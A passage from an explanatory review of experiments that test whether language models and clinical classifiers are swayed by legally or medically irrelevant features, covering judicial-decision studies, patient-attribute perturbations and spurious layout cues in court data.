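The effect of precedent is the difference between the row averages, 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. The effect of sympathy is the difference between the column averages, 70% − 50% = 20 points. Each row contains both kinds of defendant and each column both kinds of precedent, so the two effects do not get mixed up. The interaction, which measures whether the effect of sympathy depends on the precedent, is (90 − 70) − (50 − 30) = 0.

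The design combines a directional test with an invariance test, so a model that affirmed every conviction would not pass for an impartial judge.

Human participants often read only one version, because someone who saw two could guess what the researcher had changed. Researchers can run a model on all four versions in separate sessions, many times each. The repeated runs measure how much the model's output varies on that appeal, but they don't show whether the result holds for other appeals.

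### Judges, students and GPT-4o on the same appeal

The best-known comparison builds on an experiment in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a lightly altered war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal, with briefs that focused on one easily understood legal issue. The experiment independently varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant.

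The rate at which judges affirmed the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent (presumably percentage points) between the two defendants. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that its effect would be the stronger of the two. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found opposite results. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the same four versions to GPT-4o.

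| Decision-maker | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran also tried several prompts intended to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, without success.

The judges' row is based on few decisions, with about 16 judges per defendant. At that sample size, a 45-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30 points either way, and the experiment could easily have missed a 30-point effect of precedent. The results are fairly good evidence that sympathy influenced these judges, but weaker evidence that they ignored precedent.

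### GPT-5 and the car accident

Posner and Saran's follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, used the newer GPT-5 and a dispute over a car accident. It repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, in which 61 federal judges had to work out which state's law governed the case. The experiment had three factors:

- **The court:** It sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. One of these states selects the governing law by a fixed rule and the other by a more flexible standard.
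- **The connection to each state:** The location of the accident and the home state shared by the parties switched between Kansas and Nebraska.
- **Sympathy:** The materials favoured either the plaintiff or the defendant.

Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that GPT-5 chose the legally prescribed answer 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges.

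A score of 52% is about what guessing between two states would produce, but the judges may not have been guessing. In a 2021 version of their study, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap the damages. If the cap applied in half the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would score 50% without guessing. Judges also normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one, so their results after 50 minutes alone with the materials may understate how well courts handle such questions.

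In their larger experiment, Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges, so only the war-crimes appeal supports the contrast between judges who respond to sympathy and a model that does not. GPT-5's perfect score means that sympathy never changed its answer either, though it could still have made the model less certain.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is a broader study, with six vignette experiments and about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, whereas the human participants balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the litigants, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat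 less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than the humans. This effect of prompting differs a little from what Posner and Saran found, but in both studies a model told to apply the law mostly did so.

### The order of the evidence

Other experiments with some of the same models found that irrelevant factors did affect their output. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases. Each had one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and the researchers reversed the order of the passages without changing their content. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In half the conditions, the models also gave a rating after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials under the basic instructions. The human figures come from an earlier study of 120 Polish participants, some of them judges,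 prosecutors and defence lawyers.

| | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| Humans, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Humans, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating passage came last. GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as the humans, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. The program assigned cases at random, so small differences in the mix of cases may affect these averages. However, the order effect remained significant for both models after Bessis and colleagues adjusted for the case.

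Giving an early rating also changed the final one. It raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points. Among humans, it strengthened the influence of whichever passage came last. GPT-5.2's pattern was weaker and closer to the human one. A court that asked a model for a preliminary view before showing it the defence evidence could therefore get a different final answer than if it had not asked.

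Bessis and colleagues tried telling the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating. Only the instruction to reason carefully reliably reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by 0.32 points, or about a fifth. Across the two models, prompt changes had limited and inconsistent effects.

### Prestige and victimhood

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether prestige and victimhood influence models as they do people. In one vignette, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns or breaks it, and the model rates the owner's moral character. Other vignettes vary the prestige of a company accused of discrimination, the job of someone who embezzled from patients (doctor or receptionist), and the university of an expert witness in a capital case (Yale or Ohio State). Liu ran each prompt ten times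 on five models and took the human figures for comparison from earlier studies.

| | Rise in victim's moral rating (9-point scale) | Award against prestigious company, relative to ordinary one | Extra sentence for doctor | Rise in death-sentence rating with Ohio State expert (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 0.9 | 2.0 times | 2 months | 0.3 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 1.4 | 1.6 times | −1 month | 0.6 |
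| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 times | 13 months | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 times | No valid answer | No valid answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 3.1 times | −3 months | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.5 | 3.0 times | 8 months | 1.5 |

The company result is the most consistent, since all five models awarded more against the prestigious firm, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and dropping the largest would reduce its ratio from 3.1 to about 1.9. Prestige may also be relevant to damages. Employees of a leading firm probably earn more, so discrimination may cost them more, and in some courts a defendant's wealth can affect punitive damages. The doctor's job raises a similar problem, because a court might see theft from patients as a more serious breach of trust when their doctor commits it.

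The expert-witness result is hard to interpret. Liu expected a more convincing expert to make a death sentence less likely, but this expert testified that the defendant was fit to stand trial, which could make one more likely. Liu also tested whether models, like people, judge a sexual assault victim's character less favourably if she had first consented to intimacy. Only two models rated both versions, and each gave both the maximum score of 9, so a ceiling effect could have hidden a difference.

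### Defendants' statements to simulated jurors

The largest of these experiments, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), asked 20 models to play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who did not. Each defendant appeared with and without an emotional courtroom statement. The twelve juror profiles ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The model chose a charge or "not guilty". An expert had scored the severity of every possible verdict from 0 to 15.

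For defendant *i* and juror *j*, the effect of the statement is:

SE*ᵢⱼ* = severity without the statement − severity with it

A positive value means that the statement helped the defendant. The table shows four of the 20 models.

| Model | Average effect | Lighter verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
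| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

On average, the statements helped defendants with five models and hurt them with the other 15. Wu connects this with research on human juries, in which emotional appeals can backfire. However, some verdicts would probably have changed even if the model had decided the same version twice. GPT-5.5 gave nearly equal numbers of lighter and harsher verdicts, which is what random variation would produce. Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly three times as many lighter verdicts as harsher ones, so randomness is a much less likely explanation for its changes.

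These statements are also poor distractors, because they contain relevant evidence as well as emotion. In one example, a woman accused of stabbing her partner tells the jury that he came at her with a bottle. That is evidence of self-defence, and a juror who believes it should reconsider the charge. A cleaner test would compare her statement with an equally emotional one that left out the bottle.

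Wu found that a match between the juror's background and the defendant's mattered more than other single factors. Simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants like themselves, and their assigned ideology strongly affected the severity of their verdicts. Both findings resemble patterns in research on real juries, but the prompt told each model which person to imitate. A model that convincingly plays a partisan juror is following its instructions, and it might set those biases aside if asked to apply the law neutrally.

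### Scenery around legal questions

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) were interested in people who go to court without a lawyer. Legal test questions usually present only the relevant facts, in a sensible order, whereas someone without legal training may bury them in a long story. Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, and added sentences describing beautiful scenery. Some versions had 10 or 30 of these before the question and the same number after it. Others had two between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer choices.

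The additions generally lowered the accuracy of three small models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) and changed their ranking. Lou and Shin present this as a preliminary demonstration. They removed all line breaks from the padded questions, so if the original questions kept them, some of the drop in accuracy may come from the formatting.

Scenery does not point to any answer, so it would serve as neutral filler in a distractor test. The experiment shows that even this kind of extra text can make legal answers worse. Lou and Shin expect irrelevant details closer to the dispute to do more harm. They did not test this, but it fits the medical exam results for distractors that point to a wrong answer.

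### Why the experiments disagree

Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because some models appear on both sides of it. Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal, but its guilt ratings changed by more than a point when Bessis and colleagues reversed the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely followed legal rules when Katz and Zamir told them to, but awarded two to three times as much against a prestigious company. The tasks and the irrelevant factors must account for some of the disagreement.

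One difference between the tasks is how far the law determines the answer. A choice-of-law rule points to one state, but no rule determines whether mixed evidence deserves a 4 or a 5 on a guilt scale, or whether discrimination is worth $12 million or $25 million. An irrelevant detail can therefore influence those numbers more easily. Wu deliberately wrote controversial cases, and the models' decisions were unanimous in only three of the 500. In medical exams, too, irrelevant text had more effect when the model was close to choosing another answer.

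Experiments that record only a yes-or-no decision can miss small effects. A change in GPT-5.2's rating from 4.8 to 5.0 shows up as an effect on a ten-point scale, but it would rarely change a verdict of guilty or not guilty. If Posner and Saran had also asked for the probability of affirming, they might have found a small sympathy effect, or more convincing evidence that there was none.

Some irrelevant factors are also easier to recognise than others. Lawyers commonly treat a defendant's likeability as an influence to resist, and a model trained on legal writing has probably encountered that idea many times. The effect of evidence order is harder to guard against, because there is no irrelevant sentence to ignore. Recognising irrelevance may not be enough, though, since OpenExempt's opinion statements lowered some models' scores despite having no legal force.

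Familiar materials are another possible explanation. Spamann and Klöhn published their war-crimes experiment in 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of it that identified the factor that was supposed to be irrelevant. Liu altered names, numbers and settings to reduce this risk. None of these studies varied the question, the output scale and the type of irrelevant factor one at a time, so the explanations remain plausible guesses.

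### Is sympathy a distractor?

So far, this comparison has treated sympathy as irrelevant, as a formalist would. Formalists hold that a judge should apply legal rules to the facts, whoever the parties are. Rachlinski (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants. Weinberg and Nielsen, in *Examining Empathy*, recount that Senator Jeff Sessions defended this view during Sonia Sotomayor's US Supreme Court confirmation process, arguing that whether one calls it empathy, prejudice or sympathy, "it is not law".

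Legal realists reply that rules alone do not explain how judges decide, and that experience, judgement and social context also play a part. The 2016 experiment supports this as a description of judges, but showing that judges ought to decide this way requires a further argument. Sotomayor offered a modest one at her hearing when she said that life experience can help a judge understand certain facts. Posner and Saran go further, arguing in a passage quoted by Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad moral, social or policy outcome.

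They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students. They reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience in April 2026, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

The comparison with students is less decisive than it sounds, because professionals may be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's likeability. The judges' written reasons also count against the realist defence. If sympathy was a good reason to affirm or reverse, they could have said so, but they wrote about precedent and policy. Posner may be right that official explanations often differ from how judges really decide, but a losing party cannot answer a reason that the judge leaves out.

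The choice between these views changes a model's score even when its decisions stay the same. In the four versions of the imaginary appeal, Model A always follows precedent. Model B does too, except that it reverses a sympathetic defendant's conviction when precedent favors affirming it. One realist standard permits mercy in exactly that situation, so B's exception is correct under that standard.

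| Version | Model A | Model B | Formalist answer | Realist answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports conviction, unsympathetic | Affirm | Affirm | Affirm | Affirm |
| Precedent supports conviction, sympathetic | Affirm | Reverse | Affirm | Reverse |
| Precedent opposes conviction, unsympathetic | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse |
| Precedent opposes conviction, sympathetic | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse |
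| **Score for Model A** | | | **100%** | **75%** |
| **Score for Model B** | | | **75%** | **100%** |

A formalist would treat the second row as an invariance test, while a realist would treat it as a directional test. A tester who does not want to take sides can score the other three rows, where both models get 100%, and report the second row separately as a measure of how sympathy affects each model's judgments.

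The same question affects the result for GPT-5. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. Judges followed the law more often under the fixed rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant. If some of their departures under the standard were legitimate, their 52% score understates how well they did, and GPT-5's 100% score includes cases where another answer would also have been acceptable.

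Relevance also depends on the legal question. A defendant's remorse may be irrelevant to whether a court had jurisdiction but matter a good deal to the sentence. A tester can reduce the ambiguity by telling the model which question to decide and by what standard. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that models will largely follow such instructions, so a tester who tells a model to follow the law can fairly count a response to sympathy as an error. That instruction doesn't help a court that wants a model to balance law and fairness, which the models Katz and Zamir tested failed to do.

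Neither formalism nor realism gives a judge reason to think a defendant guiltier because of scenery or because the prosecution's evidence came last. GPT-4o's order effect is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than a response to sympathy would be. GPT-5.2's smaller order effect is also a fault, though it would change fewer verdicts.

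## Changing patient attributes and writing style when no answer is known to be right

It is hard to test whether a classifier relies too heavily on a patient's sex, age or way of writing, because the recorded diagnoses available for comparison are not gold labels in the way that an examiner's answers are. Doctors, like judges, can reasonably reach different decisions about the same case, and a hospital record shows only what one team concluded.

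In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021), van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues asked doctors to check a classifier's predictions for 20 intensive-care patients. In 60% of the cases, the note contained signs of a diagnosis or procedure that was missing from the hospital's codes. In 85%, the doctors considered a prediction medically reasonable even though it counted as wrong under those codes.

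Better coding would fix only part of this. A record shows only one of the ways a patient's care could have gone, and nobody can observe the others. The recorded care may also reflect bias. If doctors often missed heart disease in women, a classifier that missed it too would score well against their records.

### Comparing versions of the same patient

In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021) took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and made several versions of each note that differed only in one characteristic of the patient, such as gender. They then compared a classifier's average prediction across the versions instead of scoring the predictions.

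For a version *i* with average predicted probability *p*ᵢ, the shift is the difference from the average of the *N* other versions:

*c*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ − (Σ *p*ⱼ) / *N*

Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the shift makes sense, because this comparison, unlike an ordinary invariance test, does not assume that the shift should be zero.

The three classifiers predicted which of 1,266 groups of diagnoses a patient would have at discharge and whether the patient would die in hospital. They were versions of BERT that had received different medical training before learning these tasks from the same notes. The table shows their AUROC and some of their average mortality predictions. For mortality, AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived.

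| | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, diagnoses | 83.8% | 83.5% | 82.8% |
| AUROC, mortality | 84.3% | 84.0% | 82.6% |
| Predicted mortality, female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Predicted mortality, male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Predicted mortality, transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| Predicted mortality, no ethnicity stated | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| Predicted mortality, white | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
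| Predicted mortality, African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |

The classifiers' AUROCs were within two points of each other, but their behaviour differed. CORe's mortality predictions rose with age and reproduced peaks in the training data. BioBERT's hardly changed with age until the note described the patient as over 90. When the researchers changed gender or ethnicity, PubMedBERT, the most accurate of the three, showed the largest shifts in predicted diagnoses. It predicted most diagnoses less often for transgender patients, only seven of whom were in the training data.

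Some shifts were medically plausible, such as BioBERT predicting a lower probability of urinary tract disorders for men, but others were not. For example, all three classifiers predicted a higher risk of irregular heart rhythm at 73 than at 74, probably because they had learned separate associations for each number instead of treating age as a scale.

The mortality shifts in the table are small. CORe's prediction for transgender patients is 1.3 percentage points below the average of its other two gender versions, and the other classifiers' shifts are smaller. But these are averages, and larger changes in individual notes can cancel out. If an edit raised the predicted risk by ten points in half the notes and lowered it by ten in the rest, the average shift would be zero. The ethnicity comparison also has no version with a neutral filler word, so part of the drop from "no ethnicity stated"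 could come from adding any word.

PubMedBERT's average predicted mortality was about three times the actual rate of roughly 10%. AUROC also misses this difference because it measures only how patients are ranked. These classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any system that outputs a probability.

### Advice from models and medical students

Researchers can also compare a model with people who have read the same edited cases, as in the experiments on judges. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 cases: 50 computer-written summaries of cancer patients with a message from each patient, 50 health questions from Reddit, and 100 exam-style descriptions. The edited versions brought the total to 800 texts.

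For the cancer messages and Reddit questions, a language model swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or rewrote the text in an uncertain or a "colourful" (more emotional) style. The exam-style cases became a conversation between two AI agents playing doctor and patient, or a summary of that conversation. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered three yes-or-no questions about each text, namely whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

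Three medical students, from a group of 36, also answered these questions for each text. The paper calls the students clinicians, though some were in their first year. They recommended managing at home much more often than the models did, and agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 for most versions).

Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that gender and style affected the models more than the humans. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one:

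MI = Σ *P*(*a*, *b*) log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

Here *a* and *b* are the answers before and after the edit. A low value is supposed to indicate unstable decisions, but it can also mean that the answers hardly vary from patient to patient. Suppose a model recommends home management for the same 2 of 100 patients before and after an edit. Its mutual information is only 0.10 (using natural logarithms), although no answer changed. Suppose the students recommend it for 40 patients each time but change their answer for 20 of the 100. Their mutual information is 0.18, so they appear more stable than the model. Most of the real models almost never recommended home management, so this measure is weak evidence that they were less stable than the students.

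The rates of agreement between students and models also cast doubt on the conclusion about style. The table shows how often the students' majority answer about home management matched the models' majority answer.

| Version | Cancer messages | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 54% |
| Gender swapped | 44% | 50% |
| Gender removed | 44% | 42% |
| Uncertain | 54% | 62% |
| Colourful | 94% | 84% |

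For the cancer messages, every model except Palmyra-Med almost always answered "no". Agreement could therefore rise from 38% to 94% only if the students switched to "no" in about half the cases, apparently because of the colourful style.

They may have been right to change it, because the rewriting altered more than the style. In one original message, a patient who had nearly fainted asked what she could do to feel better. The colourful version added that she was seriously worried about her health and asked whether she should go to the emergency room. The uncertain version suggested low blood pressure as a cause. The uncertain style also lengthened the Reddit questions from an average of 164 words to 264.

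By contrast, changing the format had a large effect on the students' recommendations but little effect on the models' average recommendations. Students who read summaries recommended home management over 30% more often than those who read the original descriptions, and recommended tests or other resources about 20% less often. No student read two versions of the same case, so some changes in individual cases reflect disagreement between students, but that would not explain such a consistent shift towards less care.

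The summaries also lost information. One original described a 45-year-old man and reported what a doctor found on examining his skin. The summary left out his age and sex and presented the examination findings as his own account. A reader could reasonably think the summarized case less serious, so the models' steadiness is not necessarily a strength.

### How much of the effect is due to gender?

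Language models can change their answers after almost any edit. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), measured these changes with the cancer messages, the Reddit questions and nearly the same models. They measured how often advice changed when a model answered the unedited text again, then subtracted that rate from the rate for each edit. The table shows the resulting differences for advice about home management.

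| Edit | Additional changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 |
| Uncertain style | 9.8 |
| Colourful style | 12.9 |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice only 1.4 points more often than adding spaces did, and the margins of error are about 3 points either way. Most of the 7.8 points could therefore come from a general sensitivity to small changes in the text. Without the other rows for comparison, the 7.8 points would look like clear evidence of gender bias.

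*Compared to What?* (2026) compared the effects of gender swaps and paraphrases in medical exam questions. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the swaps had no significant effect beyond that of paraphrasing. On a 70-billion-parameter model, they had a modest extra effect, though the larger model was about half as sensitive to both kinds of edit.

A neutral edit can still affect some patients more than others. When the text contained extra spaces, the models in *The Medium is the Message* made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Testers should therefore compare each edit's effect between groups, even when the edit has nothing to do with gender.

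They also need to check what else a swap changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of emergency triage, excluded 22 cases that a swap would make implausible, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints. It also changed names and gender separately, because a new first name could have its own effect. The editing instructions in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) exchange "mother" and "father" along with the patient's pronouns. This would be harmless in a note that the mother drove the patient to hospital, but in a family history it could turn a mother's breast cancer into a father's, which has different implications for the patient's own risk.

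### The same note with a different gender in the prompt

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (October 2026), Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner tested the effect of patient gender without editing the notes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient in the i2b2 discharge summaries had each of 16 diseases. The prompt included the sentence "The patient is a [gender]". They ran every summary once with each gender and counted how often the answer changed.

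Overall, 25.1% of answers changed. The rate was highest for hypertension (53.5%), followed by heart failure (37.9%) and diabetes (35.1%), and lowest for gout (9.7%). Sakib and colleagues count every change as an error because the clinical evidence stayed the same.

This high flip rate probably overstates how much the model relies on gender. Discharge summaries usually contain pronouns, so one of the two prompts will often contradict the note. Some answers may have changed because of the contradiction, and the study has no control, such as a false statement about the patient's occupation, to measure this. The flip rate also depends on the prompt's wording, since a paraphrase with the same meaning lowered it from 25.1% to 21.2%.

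### Correcting the answers

Sakib and colleagues then tried to correct the model's answers without retraining it or identifying the spurious feature. Their method uses the model's internal layers, but it doesn't change the internal activations. At each layer, software calculates a margin, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". It compares the margin at an early layer, *m*ₑ, with the margin at the last layer, *m*ₗ, and chooses a correction *e*:

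- If both margins favour the same answer and the last is larger in size by more than a threshold τ, *e* = *m*ₑ, which reinforces that answer.
- If both favour "Yes" but the margin has not grown by that much, *e* = −*m*ₑ, which pushes the model towards "No".
- In all other cases, *e* = 0 and the answer stands.

The software then replaces the final margin *m* with:

*m*′ = *m* + 2α*e*

On the i2b2 summaries, τ and the correction strength α were both 0.5. If the early margin was 1.2 and the final margin 1.0, the preference for "Yes" did not grow, so *e* = −1.2, the new margin is −0.2, and the answer changes to "No".

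The table shows the results for i2b2 and two other datasets. One concerns eligibility criteria for clinical trials, and the test again changes the gender in the prompt. In the other, the model determines whether a note records drug use, and the test removes mentions of alcohol and smoking.

| Task | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
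| 16 diseases | 25.1% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 1.3% |
| 13 trial criteria | 37.2% | 33.9% | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Drug use | 31.7% | 16.8% | 78.9% | 2.7% |

The correction modestly reduced gender flips overall. The reduction was larger for some diseases, including hypertension (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%), but flips became more common for two others. Paraphrasing the prompt had reduced the overall rate by about as much, and combining the two methods lowered it to 16.1%.

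The 1.3% figure understates the harm, because most of the model's answers were already right. Going by the published rates, the method corrected about 400 disease labels and spoiled about 200. For venous insufficiency, it spoiled 39 more than it corrected. The method also had to be tuned separately for drug use. With the values chosen for the disease labels, it would have made three more errors on drug use than it removed.

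Two earlier methods that do steer internal activations improved accuracy less. Each needed 30% of the summaries for training. On the rest, one corrected 3 more answers than it made wrong and the other 19 more, compared with 146 for the new method. These accuracy figures don't show how much activation steering reduced the gender flips. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings introduced more errors than it removed.

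### When a patient's sex should affect the prediction

Suppose a disease affects 8% of women and 4% of men. If a note contains no other useful information, the best estimate of the patient's risk is the rate for their sex. In a population with equal numbers of women and men, a classifier that ignored sex would have to estimate 6% for everyone, which is too low for women and too high for men.

When the note does contain evidence, its strength can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence appears in patients with the disease than in those without it. Bayes' rule combines this with the initial risk:

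odds after reading the note = initial odds × likelihood ratio

An initial risk of 8% is odds of 8 to 92. The table assumes that the evidence is equally informative for women and men.

| Evidence in the note | Likelihood ratio | Risk for a woman | Risk for a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8% | 4% |
| Suggestive symptoms | 20 | 63% | 45% |
| Strong evidence, such as a confirmed diagnosis | 2,000 | 99.4% | 98.8% |

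If the classifier outputs "present" whenever the risk exceeds 50%, the woman with suggestive symptoms gets a different label from the man, although their notes are otherwise identical. Both labels follow from the evidence and the threshold. When the evidence is strong, sex makes almost no difference to the risk, so a label that changed with sex would be an error.

Whether a note records a disease is a question about the text, so the patient's sex should not change the answer. If the note states that the patient has type 2 diabetes, the answer is "yes", and if it mentions nothing relevant, the answer is "no", however common the disease is among similar patients. A classifier that answers "yes" for women and "no" for men on otherwise identical notes is guessing from the patient's sex instead of relying on what the note records.

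The i2b2 prompt falls between the two questions. The model must decide whether the patient has the disease, using "implicit clinical indicators" as well as explicit mentions, but must answer "No" if there is no evidence. A patient's sex might legitimately change the answer in a few borderline cases, but base rates are a poor explanation for most of the flips. Gout is much more common in men, and gallstones are more common in women, yet these two diseases had the lowest flip rates. Hypertension, whose prevalence differs far less between the sexes, had the highest.

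### Three limits on using base rates

Even when the task is to predict a risk, a difference in risk between two groups does not always justify different predictions for individual patients. Suppose a disease affects 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers, regardless of sex. If half of men and one in eight women smoke, the disease affects 6% of men and 3% of women. A classifier given only the patient's sex should predict twice the risk for a man. If the note also records that the patient smokes, the risk is 10% for either sex, and changing the patient's sex should not change the prediction.

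The group difference may also be an artefact of the records. Suppose 6% of men and 6% of women have the disease, but doctors diagnose two thirds of the men's cases and only one third of the women's. The records will show 4% of men and 2% of women with the disease. A classifier trained on these records would learn to predict a lower risk for women, and the recorded diagnoses would seem to confirm its predictions.

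There may be too little data to estimate a difference. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser attribute the lower mortality predictions for transgender patients to the fact that most transgender patients in the training data were young. Seven patients are too few to establish a general effect, and the model could underestimate an older transgender patient's risk.

### A rule for auditors

These cases suggest that a prediction should change with a patient attribute only when the attribute changes the correct answer to the exact question, given everything else in the note, and that the change should be in the right direction and about the right size.

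If a question is about what a note records, changing a patient attribute usually shouldn't change the answer, so an auditor can use an invariance test. The exceptions are questions whose definitions depend on the attribute. For example, a trial might exclude patients with an abnormal blood creatinine level, and laboratories commonly set different normal ranges for men and women. The same creatinine value could then make a woman ineligible and leave a man eligible.

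For a risk estimate, the auditor needs outside evidence about patients who are alike in other respects. In the example with rates of 8% and 4%, changing a man to a woman should multiply the odds by about 2.1, as long as the note's evidence means the same for both. A factor of 10, a factor of 1, or a change in the wrong direction would be a fault. If no good evidence exists, the auditor should report the shift as unexplained and ask clinicians to review it before calling it bias or medical knowledge.

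Whether a change in writing style should affect the output also depends on the change and the task. Extra spaces should never change medical advice. A frightened tone shouldn't change whether a classifier finds chest pain in a note, but a triage nurse might reasonably take it into account, especially if the patient's words also suggest worsening symptoms.

A hospital may also forbid the use of an attribute that improves predictions. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser note that the role of ethnicity in medical decisions is controversial and that clinical notes often record it incorrectly. If a hospital bars its use, an auditor can run an invariance test on the stated ethnicity and separately measure any loss of accuracy caused by the ban.

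## Spurious features found in real clinical and court data

The tests described so far check features that a tester already suspected, such as a relative's illness or a patient's sex. Other features are hard to guess because they come from the way a court or hospital produces its documents. To find them, auditors search the data for words and patterns that often appear with a particular label. They then have to test whether the classifier relies on those patterns, because a pattern can be common in the training data without affecting the classifier's predictions.

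### How a judgment's layout gives away the outcome

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* found spurious features in the cases that Chalkidis and colleagues had assembled. In most of the cases labelled as non-violations, the court never considered whether the state had violated anyone's rights. It declared them inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline or had not first gone to the domestic courts.

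The court also writes up inadmissible cases differently. Their facts section almost always opens with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, these details appear in an earlier section on procedure, which the dataset leaves out. That section also contains the first few numbered paragraphs, so the facts in admissible cases begin at a higher number.

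| Training cases | Violation | Non-violation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible cases | 0 | 2,608 |
| Cases containing "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

A rule that predicted "non-violation" whenever the text contained "represented" would be right in about three quarters of these cases. (The paper's text links the word to violations, but its own counts show the opposite.)

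Two experiments showed that trained models used these features. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a violation case, the predicted label flipped. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the model's macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, fell from 81.2% to 51.2%. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, but a model trained without the numbers reached 82.7%, so they weren't needed for good performance.

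### Text length and the respondent state

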